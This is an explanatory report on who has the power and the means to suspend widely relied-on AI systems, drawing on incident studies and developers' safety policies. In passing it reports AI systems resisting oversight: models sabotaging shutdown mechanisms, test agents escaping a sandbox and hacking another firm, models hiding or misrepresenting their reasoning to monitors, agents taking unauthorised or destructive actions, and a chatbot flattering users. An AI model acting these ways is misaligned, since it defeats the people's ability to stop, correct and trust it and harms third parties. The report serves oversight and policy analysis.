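# Who can suspend a critical AI system: developers, deployers, regulators, governments and courts

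## What it means to suspend a relied-on AI system

Suspending an AI system means stopping its operation, or people's access to it, for a period after which it may be restored. Suspension does little harm when few people use the system. A relied-on AI system is one of a handful of models that hospitals, banks, government agencies and software firms use for part of their daily work, so suspending it without warning would itself cause serious harm. This makes the decision much harder, and it will often have to be made on partial and disputed evidence that the system has become dangerous.

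Several parties have some claim to decide whether an AI system should be suspended: the developer, which trained the model and usually runs it for customers; deployers, the organisations that use it in their own work; regulators; governments with emergency powers; and courts. They differ in what they know, what legal powers they hold and how much they lose when a system stops or does harm. The question arose in practice in June 2026, when a US export-control order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two of its most capable models from everyone. The legal scholar Oren Perez recounts the episode in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

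### Models, products and services

People use "the AI" to mean a model, a product built on it, or the service through which customers access that product, and stopping one does not necessarily stop the others.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that many definitions blur the boundary between "model" and "system". They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system would then be the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act draws much the same line, treating models as essential components that need something further, such as a user interface, to become systems. A general-purpose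 model can do many kinds of task, and other firms build it into their own products. The service is the running set of servers, accounts and connections that lets a customer use the product.

In an early example, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 because it objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the underlying model. The ban suspended the service, which returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the contested data may have stayed embedded in the model, where the remedy could not reach it.

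Suspending the model itself has the opposite drawback, since everything built on it stops working at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes an illustrative British financial firm whose customer-service assistant, several internal tools and software for analysing new customers' documents all depend on one outside provider's model. Staff who review each tool separately will not see the shared exposure, which becomes apparent only when someone adds up the dependencies or the model becomes unavailable.

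### Restriction, suspension, withdrawal and recall

Shutting a system down completely is the most severe of several options. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to describe what a developer can do about a model already in use. The developer can block particular users, limit how much output each user gets per hour, filter outputs or remove features, prohibit high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. All of these except shutdown are restrictions, which keep the system running but reduce access to it or what it can do.

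Their worked scenario shows how a restriction can spare the people who rely on a system most. A fictional company raises its hourly limit on prompts, users build autonomous agents on the model, and some of those agents are involved in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has listed in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the limit several months later.

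Developers already have some of these tools. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in operation, reports that Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access for breaking its usage policy, with no documented route of appeal as of May 2026. When OpenAI retires older models, it announces this ahead of time, allows a transition period of varying length and leaves customers to move their own work to another model. Unlike these planned, permanent retirements, an emergency suspension may give customers no time to prepare and no end date.

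EU product law has two further terms, withdrawal and recall. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider (roughly, the developer), take it out of service or disable its use. So only a recall applies to a copy that a hospital already runs.

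That distinction suits physical goods better than hosted models. A bank that uses a model on the developer's servers has no copy of it, so the bank's use ends as soon as the developer stops responding to its requests. If the bank has downloaded the model, the distinction applies again, but a recall may be impossible to enforce. O'Brien and colleagues limit their scheme to models whose developers still control access, and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released models.

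### Six places to halt an agent

Agents are the hardest AI systems to stop. They plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as browsers, file systems and payment accounts. They are not a separate legal category in Europe. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface.

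An agent's work is split between a model and a conventional program, which matters a good deal for stopping the agent. When the model "sends" an email, it only produces a request. The program, which holds the password to the mail account, reads the request and sends the message. Perez adds that the model and the program usually run on servers belonging to different firms.

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI agent to reorder medicines. The agent's model runs on its developer's servers and works out which medicines are running low. The agent's program runs on a server the hospital rents from a cloud company. It sends the model stock figures and places the resulting orders through interfaces to the pharmacy database and the suppliers' websites. Both the model and the program depend on processors and electricity. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene in such an arrangement.

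| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | New output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Access to a particular tool | A program that may retry, substitute another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | That running copy of the program | The model, for everyone else who uses it, and the chance of restarting the program elsewhere |
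| The model's servers | Developer | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with its tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Access to computing hardware | Chips already acquired, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment on that supply | Effects on other systems, and possibly corrupted logs |

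None of these ways of halting a system reverses what it has already done. If the hospital's agent has ordered ten times the insulin it needs, people still have to cancel the order, recover the payment and correct the stock records. Cutting the power can make this harder by destroying the logs that show what the agent did.

Perez acknowledges that the list is not exhaustive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested communicated through a shared software repository that they were supposed to read but not modify. That channel is a seventh place where someone might have intervened.

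Perez collects evidence that an agent may not stop when told to. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were contrived, and the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios. Even that rate is too high for an emergency stop. The program is a better target because it is ordinary software, so revoking its password or closing its account works whatever the model writes.

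Ways to intervene through hardware are less developed. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) considered it fairly straightforward to shut down AI confined to data centres, but were unsure whether anyone could shut down AI that had spread across personal computers. They saw no technological hurdle to data-centre controls, but gave controls built into chips their lowest readiness rating, which they reserved for measures without even a functional prototype. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments and found none in force that covers a deployment's servers, processors or power supply.

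### Authority without capacity, and the reverse

Nobody in the table controls all six sites, so it is useful to distinguish authority, the legal right to order or carry out a stop, from capacity, the practical ability to make the system stop. The hypothetical hospital has both over its own use of the agent, but neither over the model, which other hospitals are also using. A regulator may have authority over a developer but no access to its servers, so its order works only if the developer obeys. A cloud company may be able to shut down many customers' programs without any public mandate to judge which of them are dangerous.

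People who should not be able to suspend a system can also gain the capacity to do so. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command that anybody can issue is a security vulnerability, so the system has to check who is issuing it and whether that person is entitled to.

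Dependence reduces an organisation's capacity to suspend a system less noticeably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps both its legal authority and its physical access but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The financial firm described earlier also replaced the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model. If it did not keep the rules, it can still switch the model off in a second, but nothing will then monitor the payments. An organisation can guard against this by maintaining a fallback, keeping staff who remember how to do the work, and rehearsing the changeover.

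### Missed stops and mistaken stops

Even when a stop control needs no expertise or permission, people can fail to use it in an emergency or use it needlessly. Perez's example is the red button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. But a needless emergency stop can also injure riders, and Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

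A missed stop means leaving a system running when it should have been suspended, and a mistaken stop means suspending one that was safe enough to keep running. Making the stop button more conspicuous reduces missed stops and probably increases mistaken ones. Both terms are defined by the odds at the time of the decision. If a system had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, suspending it was not a mistaken stop just because the catastrophe would never have happened.

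What counts as safe enough? Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do if left running, and *C* the cost of suspending it. Suspension costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Leaving the system on costs *pH* on average. Society should therefore suspend when *C* < *pH*, which is to say when

*p* > *C*/*H*.

Doctors face the same problem when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. The model gives separate values to four outcomes: treated and ill, treated and well, untreated and ill, and untreated and well. If both treated outcomes are worth −*C*, untreated and ill is worth −*H*, and untreated and well is worth zero, the threshold reduces to *C*/*H*. The threshold varies greatly with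 the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, with chemotherapy, for which they want near certainty.

Suppose that suspending a widely used model would cost $2 billion and that the danger, if real, would do $100 billion of harm. Society should suspend the model once the probability that the danger is real passes 2%.

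No individual decision-maker faces those totals, however. One that bears a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the cost compares *bC* with *paH*, and suspends only when

*p* > *bC*/(*aH*).

This is the decision-maker's private threshold, and the ratio of *a* to *b* determines how distorted it is. If the two are equal, they cancel out, and the decision-maker acts exactly when society would want it to, however small its stake.

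A developer might bear 5% of the harm (*a* = 0.05), assuming most victims are strangers whose losses it will never fully repay, and 50% of the cost (*b* = 0.5), because much of the lost revenue is its own. It would then wait until *p* reaches 20% before suspending the system. A regulator might bear 50% of the harm, as blame for a disaster it failed to prevent, and 5% of the cost. It would act when *p* reaches 0.2%.

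These shares are invented. A real developer might carry far more of the harm through lawsuits, and a real regulator might suffer badly for a shutdown that left hospitals without a tool they needed. But the example shows how two parties can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. At *p* = 10%, waiting costs society $10 billion on average and suspending costs $2 billion. The developer's share is $0.5 billion if the system stays on and $1 billion if it is suspended, so the developer leaves it on. At *p* = 1%, waiting costs society $1 billion on average, less than suspending. The regulator's share is $0.5 billion if the system stays on and $0.1 billion if it is suspended, so the regulator suspends it.

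On these numbers, a missed stop wastes an expected $8 billion and a mistaken stop $1 billion. But mistaken stops could do more damage in total if they happen often enough, as when a regulator stops the system at 1% alarms that occur every month, while a developer keeps it running through 10% alarms that occur once a decade.

The rule also assumes that suspension prevents all of the harm, which the six sites give good reason to doubt. If a halt prevents only half, the social threshold doubles to 4%. The rule treats *C* as fixed, though the cost grows with every day of the outage and is lower if deployers have kept a fallback. It also measures everything in dollars, but money can't reverse a death or recover a leaked weapon design. Irreversible harm is a reason to act at lower odds, although a suspension can cause it too, for instance when a patient is treated too late.

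Another difficulty is that nobody observes *p*. If one competent expert puts it at 0.1% and another at 10%, the average is about 5%, which is high enough to justify suspension under the formula, but the formula can't show which expert is right. Waiting for better evidence may be better than acting on that average, provided the danger is unlikely to strike in the meantime. A short suspension can also allow a few days to run the test that settles the matter.

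### Five tests for whoever decides

These considerations suggest five tests for anyone who might hold the power to suspend an AI system. The tests cover similar ground to the questions Perez uses to analyse stopping: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. They also treat the decision-maker's own incentives separately.

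Information is the ability to estimate *p* reasonably well, which requires access to test results, logs and reports from users. Speed is the time between a credible warning and the system actually stopping, and it matters because a suspension can't prevent harm that has already happened. Conflict of interest is the gap between a decision-maker's private threshold and the social one. Reach is how much of the activity the decision-maker can halt, measured in sites, users and countries.

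The legitimacy of a suspension depends on whether the law grants the power, whether the decision-maker has to give reasons, and whether the people who bear the loss can contest the decision before someone independent. It doesn't depend on the arithmetic, so a company or an official could have a private threshold of exactly 2% and still have no right to impose a $2 billion loss on everyone else.

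## Who has stopped AI systems so far

The most detailed record of who stops AI systems comes from Perez, who went through the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of news reports about harms and near harms involving AI. For each incident, Perez examined what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether anything could have.

### How the study worked

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, the earliest from 2003. Perez set aside 80 of them to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, then answered three questions fixed in advance: whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Excluding the 187 incidents in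 which AI was incidental left 1,213.

The models gave the same answer to the first question in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents ended without a stop and two coders who usually guessed "no stop" would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when one answer is this common, but 0.32 is still low.

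Perez decided many of the hard cases personally and settled most other disagreements with six written rules. In the remaining disagreements, a contested stop counted as a stop, which works against the study's thesis that harmful AI is rarely stopped. Counting those cases as having no stop would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

### Institutions did most of the stopping

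Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. In the other 241, private organisations' decisions stopped it in 76 cases, orders from agencies or executives in 58, court orders in 41, and cut-offs by infrastructure firms, such as platforms and cloud companies, in 34. Technical cut-offs built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, with 32 cases.

One private decision was Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay, an entertainment chatbot for young Americans that it launched on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had exploited a vulnerability to make Tay post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft promised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) to bring it back only when confident of anticipating such attacks better. The company could see the problem itself and had the authority and capacity to act. It also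 had very little to lose, because Tay was a day old and nobody relied on it.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended testing in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, KQED reported, and two months later the company left Arizona, cutting about 300 jobs. The car's software had determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard. But according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

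Perez gives each incident a single code, which hides cases in which several decision-makers acted. The Uber case is coded as a private decision, although Insurance Journal notes that Arizona's governor also suspended the company's testing permit that month. Perez codes "robodebt", an automated system that the Australian government used to claim back welfare payments, as a court-ordered stop, but the government had already stopped raising debts by the disputed method when the court ruled.

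The private category also combines developers with deployers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that one organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of 962 incidents from the same database. In those cases, nobody had to settle which of the two should decide.

Deciding what counts as a stop is harder. The coding rules exclude withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez records no stop in that case. Uber's decision to halt its tests does count as a stop, although its car had also already done its harm. It is hard to see a principled difference between the two cases, and counting the mall's decision as a stop would add to the private total.

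### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. According to Perez, 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority, meaning that the technical means existed but nobody had the power to use them or to require their use. In the remaining 126, the necessary technology had not been built. The study contains no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

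COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how a legal gap can keep a system in use even when suspending it is technically possible. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years, while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. The courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and no other institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

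A 2016 crash illustrates the technical gap. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the car's driver. An order to stop would not have helped him, because no system yet existed that could recognise the hazard in time.

Legal gaps dominate the total, but the pattern reverses for physical harms and for systems that act with little supervision.

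| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

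"Agentic" here covers not just the software agents described earlier but any system that pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision, including self-driving cars. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. Among the physical harms, 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or harmful medical advice.

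Software agents can also act too fast for any institution to stop them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage. No manager, regulator or judge can reach a decision in nine seconds, so only a safeguard already in place, such as a backup the agent could not delete, would have helped.

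### Deepfakes and the legal gap

The finding that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on one coding rule. The scheme automatically classifies harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez reasons that the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content, with a cross-border remedy. But the scheme also records that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, which seems to be a technical gap.

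Perez tests the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it settled a disagreement between the two models. The legal share falls from 80% to 77% if those cases are recoded as stops that were available but unused, and to 68% if they are recoded as technical gaps. This test is too weak, because the models also applied the rule when they agreed. In a keyword search, both models' explanations cite the rule for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Recoding those 249 as technical would cut the legal share to about 41%, and technical gaps would outnumber legal ones.

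"Missing authority" also needs careful reading. A company can normally switch off its own product, but it is unclear whether a stop counts as available when the company has no duty to make it. In 273 of the 972 cases, the models disagreed over whether a stop was available or merely possible. The study called these stops available by default, but the deepfake rule overrode the default in some cases, including that of the biased images produced by DALL-E Mini, an image generator. The operator could presumably have withdrawn the generator, but nobody outside the company could force it to.

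The figures for physical and agentic systems don't depend on the deepfake rule in the same way, but they have other weaknesses. The breakdown was added after the plan was registered. The models also agreed less often on a system's autonomy and the type of harm than on what stopped it, so Perez reviewed the contested labels by hand. Perez then rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting. Errors at that rate would change the percentages in the smaller rows of the table, but they probably wouldn't reverse a split of 30 to 5.

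Agentic systems were stopped more often (32%) than systems assisting a human decision (23%) or non-agentic systems (18%), though these figures rely on the same uncertain labels. Institutions may be warier of autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What news reports leave out

The database contains only what journalists reported and someone then submitted. Richards and colleagues found that the reports are almost exclusively in English and that a handful of people submitted hundreds each. They also found only five official, proactive responses from developers or deployers, including responses to the incidents involving Tay and the mall robot. If companies so rarely explain themselves in public, some of the incidents recorded as "no stop" probably involved a company that quietly switched off a feature.

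The 80% figure is also not the rate of missed stops, because not every harm justifies a suspension. One user's deepfake may not be reason enough to suspend an image generator for everyone else. Mistaken stops are even harder to find in this record, because a safe system that is suspended needlessly has usually done nothing to get into a catalogue of AI harms. A successful precautionary suspension may also leave no harm to report.

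There is even less evidence about systems that people depend on. The stopped systems that Perez names include Microsoft's day-old chatbot Tay, test cars, and facial-recognition cameras in the São Paulo metro, whose passengers could travel without them. The closest example to a system people depend on is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator grounded in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two crashes. The study sorts incidents by harm and autonomy, but not by how many people depended on the system or what they lost when it stopped. Microsoft lost almost nothing by withdrawing Tay, so its quick decision is weak evidence of what a company would do with its main product.

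The record is also going out of date quickly. It ends just before Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, and editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries in May, June and July. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting interruption. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and xAI's Grok chatbot kept raising the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

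### Other counts

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate of stops in a different database, AIAAIC. It used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents. By that count, somebody had discontinued a product or feature in 47 of them (4.4%), and AI companies had done so in 39. Those responsible made public statements far more often, in 51% of incidents. Perez's figure of 20% includes court orders, agency orders and platform cut-offs. Private decisions alone stopped the system in 6.3% of Perez's incidents, which is reasonably close to 4.4%.

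Published guidance on AI risk seems to have rarely covered corrective and restrictive actions, such as restricting a system or its features. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tried to sort the responses described in a collection of 9,705 news articles using a taxonomy that MIT had compiled from 13 existing frameworks. The taxonomy had no category for these actions, so they added one.

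Incident databases cannot show what share of all AI systems are ever stopped, because nobody has a full list of systems. American medical devices are an exception. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports recalls of 43 out of 903 devices (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. In a smaller set, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports recalls of 14 of the 36 devices with adverse events (39%) and 26 of the 655 without (4%). Some of these recalls concerned batteries or locking mechanisms rather than AI. Still, the recall rate for devices with adverse events is about twice the share of incidents in which Perez found a stop. One figure counts devices and the other counts incidents, but the difference may be partly because a regulator already monitors these products.

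Government systems are a closer example of the reliance problem, since people often can't take their welfare claim or criminal case elsewhere. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned, 31 of them already in use. They looked only for cancelled systems, so their count doesn't show how often governments stop the systems they adopt. There were often several reasons for stopping a system. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 decisions, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. A company's decision to stop offering the system contributed to only 3.

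Stopping these systems could take years. Australia's Robodebt system ran for nearly four years despite government reviews, critical press coverage and legal challenges. During that time, it issued wrongful debt claims and left people to prove they owed nothing.

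## Developers deciding to withdraw their own models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it without asking anyone. It also sees the test results, usage logs and many of the complaints before any regulator does. The case for leaving the decision to developers depends on whether they would still withdraw a model when they have far more to lose than Microsoft did when it withdrew Tay.

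### What a developer can and can't see

Developers are usually better placed than outsiders to judge how dangerous a model is, but they don't always know what their models are doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking skills when they found a way onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

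Monitoring may also be getting harder. Researchers have often checked models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or shown observers a misleading version.

Developers have limited information about the harm a suspension would cause. A developer can count the requests a hospital sends, but can't tell from the count whether the hospital has a fallback or what happens to patients when the requests fail. If another firm has built a product on the model, the developer may not know who the final users are.

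### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in force since July. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones. Colleagues criticise the draft, which then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect most of the board.

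The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only when "marginal risk" plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. A company arguing from marginal risk accepts that AI is dangerous across the industry but claims that its own models add little to the danger, because its rivals' models pose much of it anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

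The trustees are well placed to resist commercial pressure. Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. They can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer, but the policy doesn't let them order a model withdrawn. They can choose directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive, though that is a slow way to deal with an emergency.

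The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead but has not made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, but Anthropic's safety measures are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies when several companies have similar capabilities and some of them are careless, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

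Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made this commitment less firm, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The Risk Reports review models already in use, but the policy contains no separate procedure for withdrawing one that sets the level of evidence required or a deadline for deciding. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an emergency alert system through which employees can report potentially harmful uses of its services. This system lets warnings reach someone who can act on them, but doesn't specify when that person should switch the model off.

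The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar chain of command. A Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The triggers are capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. OpenAI commits to reviewing safeguards if evidence emerges that they aren't working. It may relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

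OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. How far a board could go against management is less certain. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, also relies on capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low), which an internal governance body must accept before general release. The company can revise the safety case and the safeguards afterwards. Like the other two frameworks, this one is much more specific about releasing a model than about withdrawing it.

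### Stopping a product people already use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Before the launch, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

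OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new faults. An outside body could not easily have acted as quickly. But the decision also required little sacrifice, since OpenAI could restore the previous version and keep ChatGPT available.

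Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, though there was no safety emergency. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others had become attached to its manner. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and Altman acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

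The August episode suggests that customers' reliance on a model can put pressure on a developer to keep it, even when a newer one is available. Customers would probably have complained just as loudly if OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because of a danger it suspected but couldn't yet prove. OpenAI might have been right to resist those complaints, but it would have borne the financial losses itself.

Both cases show that developers can act quickly, but neither involved withdrawing a widely used model with no substitute on disputed evidence of severe harm. It is therefore uncertain whether developers would choose to withdraw a model in those circumstances. Anthropic withdrew two leading models from everyone in June 2026, but only because of a government order that it opposed.

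### Delaying a model nobody has yet

Developers have been more willing to hold back unfinished models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face intrusion, which Altman described as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The models involved were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each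 team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. This is a more definite rule for ending a pause than any in the scaling policy.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values) and to protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

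Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei also announced a pause on the general release of new advanced models. This is closer to a decision about a product, but existing customers kept the models they already had. For example, a hospital using Claude on 29 November could use it in the same way on 1 December.

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, and according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei expected this to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

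Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, expected the delay to do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The group's model gave a median effect of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The group was more impressed by another Anthropic measure, an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. It expected this wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress.

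These estimates concern how soon dangerous AI arrives, but a delay can serve other purposes. Six weeks spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft even if the model arrived on almost the same date. A company that holds back an unfinished model gives up future income and perhaps some of its lead, but its customers lose nothing they rely on. Anthropic's willingness to do this is therefore only modest evidence that it would switch off a model that earns money and supports other people's work.

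### How the conflict of interest works in both directions

Revenue is the most obvious reason for a developer to leave a model running. A developer loses sales during a suspension, and some customers will move permanently to a competitor. Investors may press it to avoid these losses. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It now has public shareholders, who can react to a suspension within minutes.

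Competition can also make staying in the market look like the responsible choice. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, they would lose their ability to do safety research while careless ones carried on. This may be true, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and it has the most incentive to do so when a suspension would lose it the most money. The argument is also weaker when a model is already causing harm, because a competitor's unsafe model doesn't justify leaving one's own running.

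Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. This suggests that a company can sometimes gain from being seen to slow down. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay, and they weren't reacting to the loss of any current product.

The opposite risk is that a developer withdraws a model needlessly. A company might exaggerate a danger in an old model to move customers to a new one, or to free the computers that run it. It might suspend a little-used product to advertise its caution, or take a model offline after a frightening news story because it fears damage to its reputation more than lost income. OpenAI made no false safety claim when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025, but the removal shows that a developer can have business reasons for withdrawing a model that many people want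 to keep.

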